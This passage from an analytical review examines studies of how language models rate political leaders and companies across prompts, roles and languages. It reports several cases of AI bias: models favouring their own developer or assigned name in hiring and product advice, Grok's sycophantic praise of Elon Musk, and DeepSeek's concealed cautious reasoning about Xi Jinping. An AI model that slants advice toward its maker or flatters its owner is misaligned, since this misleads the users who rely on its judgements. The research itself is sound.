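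Claude's results fit the questionnaire view best. In Mandarin, two thirds of its usable answers came with an explanation that refused or avoided the question, yet the score counts these ratings like any others. Counting both kinds of evasion, Claude answered directly on about 49% of the English questions and 22% of the Mandarin ones. The researchers advise caution with Claude's results and with Grok's in Mandarin. The hedging figures depend on the judgement of another language model, Gemini, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion about Claude.

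### Why an even split of refusals does not rule out bias

The even split of refusals reassured Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. For Claude in English, 49.1% of the refusals concerned authoritarian leaders and 50.9% democratic ones. The two groups of leaders are nearly equal in size, so Claude refused at about the same rate for both. But the split can't be used to infer what the missing answers would have been.

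Suppose a model would answer 30 questions about a leader with 15 mild approvals (+0.33 each) and 15 mild disapprovals (−0.33 each). Its score for that leader would be 0. If it refuses ten of the questions, all of which it would have answered with "disapprove", 15 approvals and 5 disapprovals remain:

(15 × 0.33 − 5 × 0.33) ÷ 20 ≈ +0.17

The refusals have raised the score by as much as the typical gap between regime types. Suppose the model would rate autocrats at 0 and democrats at +0.15 if it answered every question, but it refuses a third of the questions about each group. If the answers it withholds about democrats would have resembled its other answers about them, their score stays at +0.15. If it would have expressed disapproval in every answer it withholds about autocrats, their score rises to +0.17, and the gap disappears even though the model refuses the same share of questions about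 both groups.

The possible error is easy to calculate. If r is the share of missing answers, then

complete score = (1 − r) × observed score + r × average of the missing answers

Claude's observed English scores were −0.09 for authoritarian leaders and +0.05 for democratic ones, with about 33% of answers missing for each group. Even if all the missing answers would have been mild, their average could lie anywhere from −0.33 to +0.33 for each group. The gap with those answers included could then be anywhere from −0.12 to +0.32, compared with the published 0.15. The same calculation for Grok in Mandarin gives a range from −0.38 to +0.54. Llama answered every English question, so missing answers add no uncertainty to its English gap.

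The ends of these ranges are unlikely, since for one group a model would have to refuse only the questions it would have answered with disapproval, and for the other only those it would have answered with approval. The other seven models' existing answers to the questions Claude skipped could narrow the ranges. If those answers were unusually harsh, Claude was probably avoiding criticism, and its scores are too high. If they were no harsher than those models' other answers, the published gap would be easier to trust.

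### Separating the wording from the leader

To separate the effect of wording from a stable difference between leaders, researchers need to ask about every leader with every version of the questionnaire. Some versions should reverse the order of the answers, and others should ask whether a leader is dishonest instead of honest. Others should change the length of the scale, add a neutral answer or let the model decline. Each rating can then be broken down as

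rating = overall average + leader + version + (leader × version) + chance

The "leader" term is the stable difference between leaders that a favourability score is supposed to measure. The "version" term shifts every leader's score by the same amount, so it can change whether a score falls above or below zero but not how leaders compare. The "leader × version" term undermines that comparison, because it is present when a new wording helps one leader more than another. If it were much larger than the leader term, the strong form of the questionnaire view would be right.

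The reliability of a comparison between leaders, as a share of the variance, is

reliability = V(leader) ÷ [V(leader) + V(leader × version)/n + V(chance)/(n × m)]

where n is the number of versions and m is the number of answers per version. Suppose the three variances are 0.04 for leaders, 0.02 for leader × version and 0.01 for chance.

| Versions | Answers per version | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
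| 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.93 |

The variances are invented, but the pattern is general. Repeating one version of the questionnaire averages out only the random variation between answers, so ten versions with one answer each give a far more reliable comparison than a thousand answers to a single version. The same data would show whether the gap between democratic and authoritarian leaders keeps its sign and rough size across versions, and whether the leaders the model declines to rate are the ones it rates harshly when it has to choose.

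With 20 leaders from each regime type, ten questions and 20 versions, such a study would take 8,000 requests per model and language, only slightly more than FavScore required.

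## The view that the score belongs to the role the model is playing

On this view, a rating of a president belongs to the character the model is playing, much as a press secretary's praise belongs to her job. Researchers test this by asking the same question and changing who the prompt says is answering it. In the strong version, the role determines the whole score, so the model has no rating of its own. In the weaker version, a leader's reputation sets a baseline that is the same in any role, and the role raises or lowers the score from there.

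### A preference that follows the name

The most detailed test started with models' preferences for themselves. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models eight pleasant words, such as "love" and "success", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "hate" and "failure", in mixed order. The model had to write one of two names, for example GPT or Gemini, after each word. The score is the share of words that favour the model's own name:

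score = (good words given to itself + bad words given to the rival) ÷ all words assigned

If GPT-4o gives itself seven of the good words and Gemini six of the bad ones, the score is 13 ÷ 16, or about 0.81. A score of 0.5 means no preference overall.

The researchers first collected 80 replies for each pair of names from the public websites of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. All three models strongly preferred their own names, with average scores between 0.867 and 0.984. But when they queried GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the preference disappeared.

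The researchers suspected the system prompt. On the website, the prompt opens by identifying the model as ChatGPT, while an API request has no such line unless the researcher adds it. Without that line, GPT-4o gave confused answers about its identity, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it routinely replied that it was based on Claude 2.0. The researchers then added one sentence to the system prompt, giving either the model's real name and developer or a rival's.

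| Model | Rival | Score with no name | Score with own name | Score with rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 0.527 | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 0.513 | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | not tested | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | not tested | 0.895 | 0.118 |

GPT-4o gave almost every good word to a rival model when told it was that rival. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much the same when told it was Claude, but split the words almost evenly when told it was ChatGPT. The effect also appeared with an invented model, Kingo. GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Kingo fell from 0.923 to 0.001 when the prompt told it that it was Kingo. The training text contained nothing about Kingo, so Kingo's reputation cannot explain the change.

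In January 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, Qwen3, DeepSeek v3.2 and Mistral Large 3. All four preferred their own names when given them (0.643 to 0.991), and the preference shrank or reversed when they were given a rival's name (0.063 to 0.606). A false name may have less effect on newer models. Four models trained to reason before answering, including Claude Sonnet 4, identified their own family in 314 of 320 answers without any system prompt, but the researchers did not test them with a false name.

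### Altman, Pichai and Amodei

Lehr and colleagues then replaced the models' names with those of chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Each score in the table is the share of words that favour the first person named.

| Model | Comparison | Score with own name | Score with rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Altman over Pichai | 0.380 | 0.090 |
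| GPT-4o | Altman over Amodei | 0.802 | 0.665 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Altman | 0.963 | 0.949 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Amodei | 0.973 | 0.959 |

GPT-4o favoured Pichai over Altman even as ChatGPT, and favoured him much more as Gemini. Altman came out ahead in 58 of 193 replies under the first name and in only 1 of 155 under the second. The pattern looks like a sum of two parts:

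score = reputation + effect of the assigned name

Reputation determined who was ahead in all four comparisons, and the assigned name changed only the size of the lead. The name had a larger effect for companies. GPT-4o's preference for OpenAI over Google fell from 0.979 when it was named ChatGPT to 0.100 when it was named Gemini, reversing the preference.

The researchers attribute the fixed part to fame and status, since Altman and Pichai are better known than Amodei. That is consistent with Amodei coming last, but it does not obviously explain why Pichai scored higher than Altman, who is also well known. A difference in the tone of their press coverage would explain that result at least as well, as we would expect on the view that scores repeat the training text.

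Gemini's scores changed very little with the name it was given. Its scores for Pichai were already close to 1, so using its own name could raise them only slightly. Using a rival's name could have lowered them much more, but the drop in the comparison with Amodei was only 0.014 and was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o's figures for Altman and Pichai are somewhat uncertain because it refused 47 of 240 requests under its own name and 85 of 240 under Gemini's. But refusals are unlikely to explain the gap. If the replies missing under GPT-4o's own name would have resembled those it gave, the 85 missing under Gemini's name would have had to average about 0.91 in Altman's favour to close the gap, compared with 0.09 for the 155 observed replies under that name.

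A bigger limitation is that the researchers never tested the executives' names without assigning the model an identity, so it is unclear whether the name ChatGPT helped Altman, the name Gemini hurt him, or both. The task also forces a choice between two people, so GPT-4o might still rate both men warmly on a thermometer despite Altman's score of 0.380.

### From word choices to ratings

Word associations may not affect more consequential judgements, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three business decisions. The models rated a job applicant, a security product and a medical chatbot on seven-point scales. The applicant's file said that he admired one AI model and thought little of another, and each product ran on one model instead of its competitor. Each request showed only one version of the file or proposal.

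In one experiment, GPT-4o under its own name gave the applicant who admired GPT an average of 5.167 and the one who admired Gemini 4.983. Under Gemini's name, the averages were 5.046 and 5.115. The effect of the name is the change in the gap:

(5.167 − 4.983) − (5.046 − 5.115) = 0.253 points

This is about 4 degrees on a feeling thermometer. Across the 12 experiments, the effect ranged from 0.055 to 0.699 points and was statistically significant in 11.

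The researchers also calculated that a randomly chosen rating of the option matching the assigned name would be higher than one of the other option 65.6% of the time. The bias was smaller than this figure suggests, because ratings of the same option varied so little from reply to reply that even a small shift made one option's rating higher in most comparisons. A manager who saw both applicants rated "slightly strong" might not notice the difference.

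The assigned name did not always determine which option the model rated higher. Gemini rated a medical chatbot that ran on Claude safer than one that ran on Gemini, even when the prompt correctly identified the model as Gemini (4.095 against 3.958). As with the executives, the name affected the judgement but was not the only influence on it. The job applicant is the closest these experiments come to a rating of a person, and he was not a public figure.

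### Whether role-play explains the effect

Lehr and colleagues think the models have a deep association between "me" and "good", which attaches to whatever name the prompt supplies. They argue that the models were not merely role-playing, by which they mean superficial compliance, in which a model that has the name ChatGPT acts as a user might expect ChatGPT to act.

In one test, they added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". If the models were only playing their assigned roles, they should then have played neutral ones. But GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini fell only from 0.943 to 0.835, and Gemini's preference for itself barely changed. In the business decisions, models chose the option matching their assigned name in 64.9% of comparisons, down from 66.1% in the same experiments without the instruction.

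This argument is weaker than it looks for the word task. The prompt still named the model, and it also told the model to choose a name for every word and not to answer randomly. It is unclear what a neutral reply would be when the question is whether "agony" goes with GPT or Gemini. Refusing could be one, and GPT-4o did refuse more often, turning down 91 of 480 requests when the prompt said "neutral" and 65 of 480 when it said "neutral and unbiased".

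The business decisions are better evidence, because a neutral adviser could have ignored which chatbot the applicant preferred. But the model could still be playing an assistant that claims to be neutral while favouring its own company. That character is believable, since many human professionals behave this way.

In another test, the researchers removed the system prompt and replaced the names with pronouns. GPT-4o gave nearly all the good words to "I", "me" and "myself" and nearly all the bad ones to "they", "not me" and "other" (0.999), and Gemini showed a weaker preference (0.780). The researchers conclude that the preference exists even when nobody has assigned a role, but a model trained as an assistant still plays that role when the system prompt is empty. People also tend to write well of themselves, and the researchers suggest that the association may come from pre-training. Running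 the task on base models would help settle this.

The researchers also tested whether mentioning a name makes models prefer it, by telling them that they were not ChatGPT or not Gemini. The results depended on the wording. When GPT-4o was told it was not Gemini, its preference for GPT was 0.771 and 0.816 with two wordings but 0.378 with a third. No denial had nearly as much effect as the original sentence, so mentioning a name does not explain the main result. But the sensitivity to wording gives the questionnaire view some support.

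Together, these experiments make superficial compliance less likely. They do not count against the broader view that a score belongs to a role, which requires only that the score depend on the character in the prompt. A single sentence moved a score from 0.943 to 0.002, which is strong evidence for that view. Supporters of the stance view can point out that the model favoured itself under every name. This could fairly count as a stance, but not one on Altman or OpenAI, because the target changes with the name.

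### System prompts and political attitudes

System prompts can also change answers to political questions. In a small case study, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave Grok 4 the F-scale, a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, first without a system prompt and then with three different ones. Two of these were internal persona prompts for Grok that had become public.

| System prompt | Average F-scale score (1 to 6) |
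|---|---|
| None | 1.97 |
| "Unhinged comedian" persona | 3.33 |
| Conspiracy theorist persona | 3.83 |
| Instruction to take authoritarian stances | 5.00 |

The score of 5.00 mainly shows that Grok 4 followed an instruction. The two personas are more informative because xAI designed them for other purposes, and the change in score was a side effect. The conspiracy theorist persona raised the score by 1.86 points, whereas the English averages of the study's eight main models differed by at most 0.90. A difference between two models' scores could therefore come from their system prompts alone.

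The F-scale mentions no politicians, and the researchers did not repeat FavScore with these personas. Ratings of famous leaders might move less, as the results for chief executives suggest, but nobody has measured this for the 197 leaders.

The case study does raise a problem for the published favourability scores. Chang and colleagues and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues all queried models through APIs rather than the apps that most people use. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preference for itself was near its maximum in one of these settings and absent in the other. A FavScore obtained through an API may likewise differ from the score the same model would get in its app.

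### DeepSeek's reasoning about Xi

A role can also include caution about particular people. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi Jinping and justify the rating, its intermediate reasoning included the phrase "a highly sensitive topic" and a note about needing to be extremely careful. It also contained a plan to acknowledge Xi's role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". The researchers report that the reasoning routinely included notes about avoiding Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, which did not appear in the final answers.

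One final answer to the question about Xi, which asked for a rating from 1 to 5, included the sentence "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership" and predicted a brighter future for China and happier lives for its people. With its "we", the answer reads more like an official statement than an AI assistant's reply, which suggests that the question had led the model to play a different character.

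Chang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning directly exposes a guardrail, a rule the developer has imposed on the model's answers. The reasoning is good evidence that DeepSeek handles Xi differently from an ordinary topic, but weaker evidence of an explicit instruction. A model can learn caution from post-training examples without a written rule, or from Chinese text whose writers avoided the same subjects. The reasoning also describes the topic as one "involving current heads of state", so some of the caution may apply to other leaders too. Comparing the reasoning about Xi with the reasoning about Macron or Biden would show how much of the caution is specific to him.

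It is also unclear how much the reasoning explains the answer. The final answer depends partly on the reasoning that comes before it, but the two do not always agree. In this example, the plan was to avoid domestic policy, but the answer praised the future Chinese people could expect under Xi. A model can also write a plausible justification for a rating it would have given anyway. To test this, researchers could delete or reverse the cautious sentences, let the model continue from the edited text, and see whether the rating changes.

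The passage also does not explain DeepSeek's high scores for Xi in the main survey, which did not ask for reasons. The same trained caution may have raised those scores, but the researchers did not show that it did.

### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025, Grok began extravagantly praising Elon Musk, who controls its developer, xAI. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) reports that the chatbot told users of X, Musk's social network, that he outperformed the basketball player LeBron James, the boxer Mike Tyson and the actor Tom Cruise. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok also called him "a better communist than Joseph Stalin". Many of the more embarrassing posts then disappeared.

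Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" (wording designed to trick a model) had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. Rolling Stone, cited by eWeek, gave this some support by reporting that users had been baiting the chatbot with increasingly absurd prompts. But Engadget notes that Musk did not explain how seemingly straightforward questions could be adversarial. The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* reports that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok appeared to bring up the praise unprompted.

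Nothing in Musk's record or reputation supports the comparison with Stalin, so Grok seems to have followed something like a rule that Musk wins every contest, including those he would not want to win. Such a rule could come from a system prompt, from training, or from enthusiastic posts about Musk that Grok drew on when it replied. Musk's statement does not show which of these was the source.

The chief executive experiments suggest that a model might favour the head of its own company a little just because the prompt names that company. This could partly explain Grok's answers, but probably not fully, since GPT-4o still preferred Pichai to Altman under the name ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues did not test Grok. The examples of Grok's answers are also not representative, because users share the funniest ones and nobody counted the ordinary replies.

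Grok's high rating of Zelenskyy in Chang and colleagues' survey suggests that a model's answers can flatter its owner without matching his opinions. However, the survey dates from March 2025 and may have involved a different version of Grok.

### When a refusal or a 50 reflects a policy

Developers can train a model to withhold opinions on politicians, or instruct it to do so in the system prompt. They have commercial and legal reasons for this, as Missouri's letters about the ranking of presidents showed. A model following such a rule should decline to give a score when the questionnaire allows it. When a number is required, the model may choose the midpoint, which a researcher could mistake for a neutral opinion.

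Something similar happened in the word-association task. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes declined to give negative words to a competitor and wrote its own name after all 16 words. The eight good words then counted as favouring Claude and the eight bad ones as favouring its rival, so the reply scored exactly 0.5, although Claude's other replies showed a strong preference for itself. Lehr and colleagues excluded such replies as a form of refusal. When they included them, Claude's politeness to its competitors made it look more neutral, and its average fell from 0.970 to 0.927 against GPT and from 0.934 to 0.862 against Gemini.

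An average near the midpoint can also hide strong preferences in individual replies. When GPT-4o had no name, its score against Gemini averaged 0.527 because the replies split almost evenly, with 125 favouring GPT, 114 favouring Gemini and one tied. The standard deviation was 0.475, close to the maximum possible of 0.5, so most replies must have given nearly all the good words to one side.

A model that rates a sitting senator at 50 may have no lean for or against her, may have too little information about her, or may be following a rule against rating politicians. Researchers can compare its ratings of other figures to help distinguish these explanations. If the model gives every sitting senator a 50 but rates long-dead presidents anywhere from 20 to 90, a rule about current politicians is the most likely explanation. If it gives a 50 only to obscure senators, lack of information is more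 likely. The probabilities the model assigns to other numbers, where available, can also reveal a lean that the score of 50 doesn't show.

Researchers often try to get past a model's policy of refusing by insisting on an answer or assigning a new role. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that Claude's results may underrepresent its "actual preferences", which assumes that Claude has preferences apart from the role it plays. On the strong version of the role view, a model has no such preferences, so one that refuses as an assistant but gives the senator a 35 as a "political respondent" has only shown how two characters answer. The 35 is no more its real opinion than the refusal is. The weaker version leaves more to discover, because if reputations hold in every role, the model should rank public figures in the same order whichever character it plays, as happened with Pichai and Altman.

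## Why the same leader gets a different score in another language

Models often give a president a different score when the question is translated into Mandarin. The four readings explain this differently. If scores repeat the training text, they should follow what people write in each language. If the questionnaire produces the scores, the translation may have caused the difference. The language may also change the role a model plays, by indicating who it is addressing. A single stable stance should produce roughly the same score in any language, so supporters of that reading must attribute the difference to the measurement or accept that the stance varies.

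### FavScore in English and Mandarin

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked their 39 questions about each leader in both languages. Authoritarian leaders scored higher in Mandarin with all eight models.

| Model | Authoritarian, English | Authoritarian, Mandarin | Democratic, English | Democratic, Mandarin | Gap, English | Gap, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
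| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.19 | +0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.20 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | +0.28 | −0.02 | +0.31 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

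In Mandarin, the gap between the scores of democratic and authoritarian leaders narrowed for six models and widened slightly for Gemini and Grok. But six of the eight models also scored democratic leaders higher in Mandarin. On average across all eight, authoritarian leaders gained 0.17 and democratic leaders 0.10, so democratic leaders shared more than half of the rise. Grok's Mandarin figures are the least reliable, because it gave no usable answer to two thirds of the questions.

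### Gemini and DeepSeek

Two of the models show why the rise in authoritarian leaders' scores is not enough to support a claim about regimes. The change in the gap is

change in gap = change for democratic leaders − change for authoritarian leaders

Gemini rates both autocrats and democrats more favourably in Mandarin. The difference between the two increases is 0.21 − 0.20, or about +0.01, so this is a level shift. A more generous translation of the answer scale could produce both increases.

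DeepSeek's scores for authoritarian leaders rose by 0.13 while its scores for democratic leaders stayed the same, so the gap between the two groups shrank by 0.13. It fell from the equivalent of one answer step on ten of the 39 questions to one step on fewer than three. A shift that affected all leaders equally would have left the gap unchanged, so DeepSeek's result, unlike Gemini's, supports a claim about the two groups of leaders.

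Even then, regime type may not be the cause. Authoritarian governments may be closer to China on average, and Chinese-language writers may write more favourably about friendly leaders whether or not they were elected. Comparing the scores of leaders whose autocracies have good relations with China with those of other autocratic leaders would help separate the two explanations.

### What the significance tests compare

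Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested the language differences by randomly swapping each leader's English and Mandarin scores 10,000 times and counting how often this produced a result as large as the real one. They describe the quantity they tested in two ways. In one passage of the appendix, it is the change in the Wasserstein distance between the two groups of leaders, which is nearly the same as the change in the gap. In a later formula, it is the distance between all leaders' English scores and all their Mandarin scores, ignoring regime type. A general rise or fall in scores from one language to the other would be enough to make the second test significant.

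The published p-values mostly fit the first description. Gemini's is 0.80, which would be very strange for the second test when both groups' averages had risen by about 0.2. Claude's is 0.25, and the other six are 0.03 or lower. Grok's 0.03 is hard to explain, because its distance changed by the same 0.01 as Gemini's and most of its Mandarin answers were missing. Grok's distance also increased, so at most five models show a statistically significant narrowing: GPT-4o, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Ministral.

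A large level shift makes the first test less sensitive, because swapping a leader's two scores then adds more noise. This may be why Claude's narrowing of 0.04 was not significant while GPT-4o's narrowing of 0.05 was.

### One language in two scripts

Chang and colleagues compared how DeepSeek and GPT-4o respond in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Mainland China introduced simplified characters in the 1950s, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau mainly use traditional ones. The communities that use the two scripts have very different media, although a phrase such as "very favourable" can be almost the same in both scripts.

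DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English, and its rating of Xi was especially high in simplified Chinese. It was more sympathetic to Western countries and leaders in English than in Chinese. A shift that raised or lowered every score together could not move these scores in opposite directions, so the language changed how favourably DeepSeek rated these leaders and countries relative to each other. GPT-4o's results were similar, though it rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did. It rated Biden and Hong Kong higher in English than in simplified or traditional Chinese.

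The difference between simplified and traditional Chinese supports the view that scores vary with the training text in each language or script. If the only cause were milder answer labels in Chinese than in English, the two scripts should have given similar scores. For DeepSeek, the researchers found statistically significant differences between every pair of languages and scripts, except between English and simplified Chinese for the United Nations. With samples this large, though, some of those differences may be tiny.

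### Nearly 4,000 political figures in six languages

The broadest study of models' views of public figures is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), who did not ask the models for opinions. They tested 19 models on 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They took the names from Pantheon, a database of famous people, and required each person to have a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. The list includes activists, writers and business people as well as politicians.

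In each test, the researchers first gave a model a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed the same model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the person who wrote it probably thought of Snowden, with five possible answers from "very negative" to "very positive". This is closer to ordinary use than a survey is, and a tendency to agree should matter little because the second question is not a yes/no question. The rating still depends on how the model judges tone in the language being tested.

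To find patterns among so many people, the researchers used GPT-4 to label each figure with political tags based on the English Wikipedia summary. The 61 tags covered such things as support for human rights, free markets or Russia. For each language, they averaged the ratings of everyone with a given tag, then centred the averages twice:

relative score = tag's average in the language − tag's average across languages − language's average difference over all tags

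The last term removes level shifts. If descriptions in Arabic scored 0.05 higher for every tag, all the relative scores would be zero.

When prompted in Chinese, models gave relatively high scores to figures who supported China and very low scores to its critics. In Russian, they gave higher scores to figures who were sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union and critical of the West. Scores in English, French and Spanish were similar to one another, and relatively high for advocates of human rights, equality and multiculturalism. In Arabic, models gave higher scores to free-market advocates.

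The developer's region had a broadly similar effect. Western models were more positive about figures associated with human rights and minority groups, while Chinese models were especially negative about critics of China. The contrast was sharpest when Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists dominated the list of people whom the American models described more favourably, while Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders dominated the list for the Chinese models.

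The study does not fully separate language from region. All 19 models answered in English, but only nine answered in Chinese, four of them from Chinese companies. A difference between the Chinese and English averages could therefore come partly from the different mix of models. The comparison would be cleaner if it used only the six models that answered in all six languages.

American models differed from one another in English, which is evidence that language is not the only influence. Gemini was more positive than Grok about figures associated with progressive causes, and Grok was more positive about those associated with national sovereignty. Buyl and colleagues suggest that developers' choices of training text and post-training methods both contribute, but they did not try to identify the causes.

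### Different text in different languages

The simplest explanation is that models learn different things about a leader from text in different languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that Turkish documents may more often support Turkey's position on the Aegean islands, while Greek documents may more often support Greece's. This fits the view that a score repeats what the training text says.

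The strongest recent support comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which found that commercial models answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. In a cross-national audit, the paper also found a stronger pro-government lean in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

Good Authority, a political science website, describes an audit of this kind with a newer model, GPT-5.5. It covered 38 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language, and measured how often answers were more favourable to those in power when the question was in the local language rather than English. This happened more often in countries with less open media. Comparing two languages for the same country keeps the government's record constant, and translation errors seem unlikely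 to vary with press freedom. But the finding is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways, such as how much people write online.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven base models and their chat versions short accounts of conflicts between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They measured favour in log-odds, where +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. All seven base models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. The average difference was only 0.32, and the largest came from a model that may already have had some assistant training. The Chinese translations were also written in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which might have encouraged pro-China answers.

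Bladon and Bent found that post-training had a larger effect than language. In English, the base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China (−0.15), but the chat version strongly favoured it (+2.91). Switching to Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China and two away from it, and the average shift was not significantly larger than in the base models. The French-made Mistral went from disfavouring France in English (−1.46) to favouring it in French (+0.45), but the size of that change is uncertain because the model assigned only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers in English.

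Pre-training text can therefore explain only part of the pattern. Post-training may have taught a model to behave differently in different languages, or to treat Mandarin as a sign that it is addressing a Chinese audience. The second possibility belongs to the role view. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports a result from Helwe and colleagues that counts against a simple version of that view. Changing the language of a political questionnaire spread models' positions about two and a half times as widely as assigning the models different nationalities.

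*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language affects different models in largely similar ways. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote neutral passages, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language, including its interaction with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12%. The average pattern of ten models had a correlation of 0.61 with the eleventh's. Overlapping training text would explain this similarity, but so would the translated prompts that all the models received.

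Almost all of the language effect in Amayuelas and colleagues' study depended on the topic, so one fixed correction per language would not remove it. Gemini's FavScore, by contrast, rose almost uniformly. The results probably differ because Amayuelas and colleagues compared a model's neutral text with its own arguments in the same language, which should cancel many of the differences that a rating scale adds. The systematic variation was only 12% of the total, and most of the rest came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language.

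### Answer words that differ in strength

Two correct translations of "disapprove" can differ in harshness. If the Mandarin label sounds harsher, a model may choose it less often, which would raise every leader's score. This explanation fits the questionnaire view and accounts for the overall shift in Gemini's scores. It explains DeepSeek's scores less well, because a change in the labels should have raised some democratic leaders' scores too.

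Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate the prompts and native speakers review them. Reviewers can catch errors of meaning but may not notice a small difference in strength, and changing one word can change the results substantially. In the study's role-model test, replacing "role model" with "exemplar" in English raised the authoritarian share of the political figures DeepSeek named from 33% to 56% in a sample of 20 countries. Asking the original question in Mandarin raised it to 63%.

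*Language Non-Invariance* tested translation more directly by giving five models its political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, first in the official translations and then in independent machine translations. The differences between languages were nearly the same in both sets, with correlations of 0.94 or higher. Using French moved the economic score of GPT-5.2, the newest model, 1.72 points to the left with the official version and 1.63 with the machine translation, on a scale from −10 to +10.

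Rewording changed the results more than retranslation did. When *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* used versions translated into German and back, GPT-3.5's shift of 2.13 points to the right in Spanish disappeared, while GPT-5.2's shift to the left in French grew to 3.06 points. The language effect remains when the translator changes, but its size depends on the wording. A FavScore study with one wording per language cannot measure how much the wording changes the effect.

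Four or five of the ten pairs of models also ranked in a different order in Spanish or French than in English, although some of those pairs were nearly tied. However, the same paper describes work by Weeber and colleagues (2026), who found very few differences between five Western European languages. Mandarin and English may differ more, both in what people write and in how well survey labels match.

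### A greater tendency to agree

Models may also agree more readily in Mandarin, whatever the question. This too belongs to the questionnaire view, and it can do more than raise everyone's score. An "approve" is worth +0.33 in FavScore, so if a random share c of a model's answers changes to "approve" regardless of the leader, then

Mandarin score = (1 − c) × English score + c × 0.33

Leaders with low scores gain most, so the gap between authoritarian and democratic leaders shrinks. With c = 0.4, Qwen's averages should rise to +0.08 for authoritarian leaders and +0.20 for democratic ones, which match its actual Mandarin scores. With c = 0.9, Ministral's averages should be +0.28 and +0.30, and its actual scores were +0.28 and +0.31. For these two models, indiscriminate agreement alone could narrow the gap.

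The formula does not work for DeepSeek. The value of c that fits its scores for authoritarian leaders, 0.42, would raise the democratic average to +0.26, but that average stayed at +0.20. The formula also predicts too high a democratic score for Llama and GPT-4o. Relative favour may therefore have changed in these three models, but the evidence for such a change in Qwen and Ministral is much weaker than their narrower gaps suggest.

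The F-scale, an authoritarianism questionnaire, provides mixed evidence on whether models simply tend to agree more in Mandarin. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, by between 0.15 and 1.07 points, and a tendency to agree could explain this because agreement always counts as authoritarian. But the size of a model's increase was almost unrelated to how much its FavScores rose overall (rank correlation −0.02), while models with larger increases tended to show a greater narrowing of the gap between regime types (+0.76). A general tendency to agree should have produced a positive correlation with the overall rise in FavScores too, although eight models is a small sample.

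The role-model test is helpful because it gives models nothing to agree with. On average, 36% of the political figures that models named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42% in Mandarin. The share rose for seven models, and significantly for five, including DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4o. It fell only for Ministral, from 43% to 38%. Ministral also had the largest narrowing in FavScore, so agreement is the more likely cause of that narrowing.

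### Different refusal rates

A model that skips more questions in one language may seem to rate leaders differently when it has only stopped giving some of the ratings. This fits the role view if the model refuses because of a policy about sensitive subjects, and the questionnaire view if the translated prompt causes formatting errors. Skipped questions are a serious possible explanation for Grok's score differences, but not for every model's.

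DeepSeek gave no usable answer to 13% of the Mandarin questions, compared with under 1% of the English ones. For missing answers to explain the whole rise in its average score for authoritarian leaders, they would have had to average about −0.86, so nearly all of them would have been "strongly disapprove". That seems unlikely, because the model's remaining answers about the same leaders were mildly positive. A simple check would be to compare only the questions about each leader that a model answered in both languages.

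### Testing measurement invariance

To compare scores between languages, researchers need to know that the same favour produces the same number in each. A simple model for one language is

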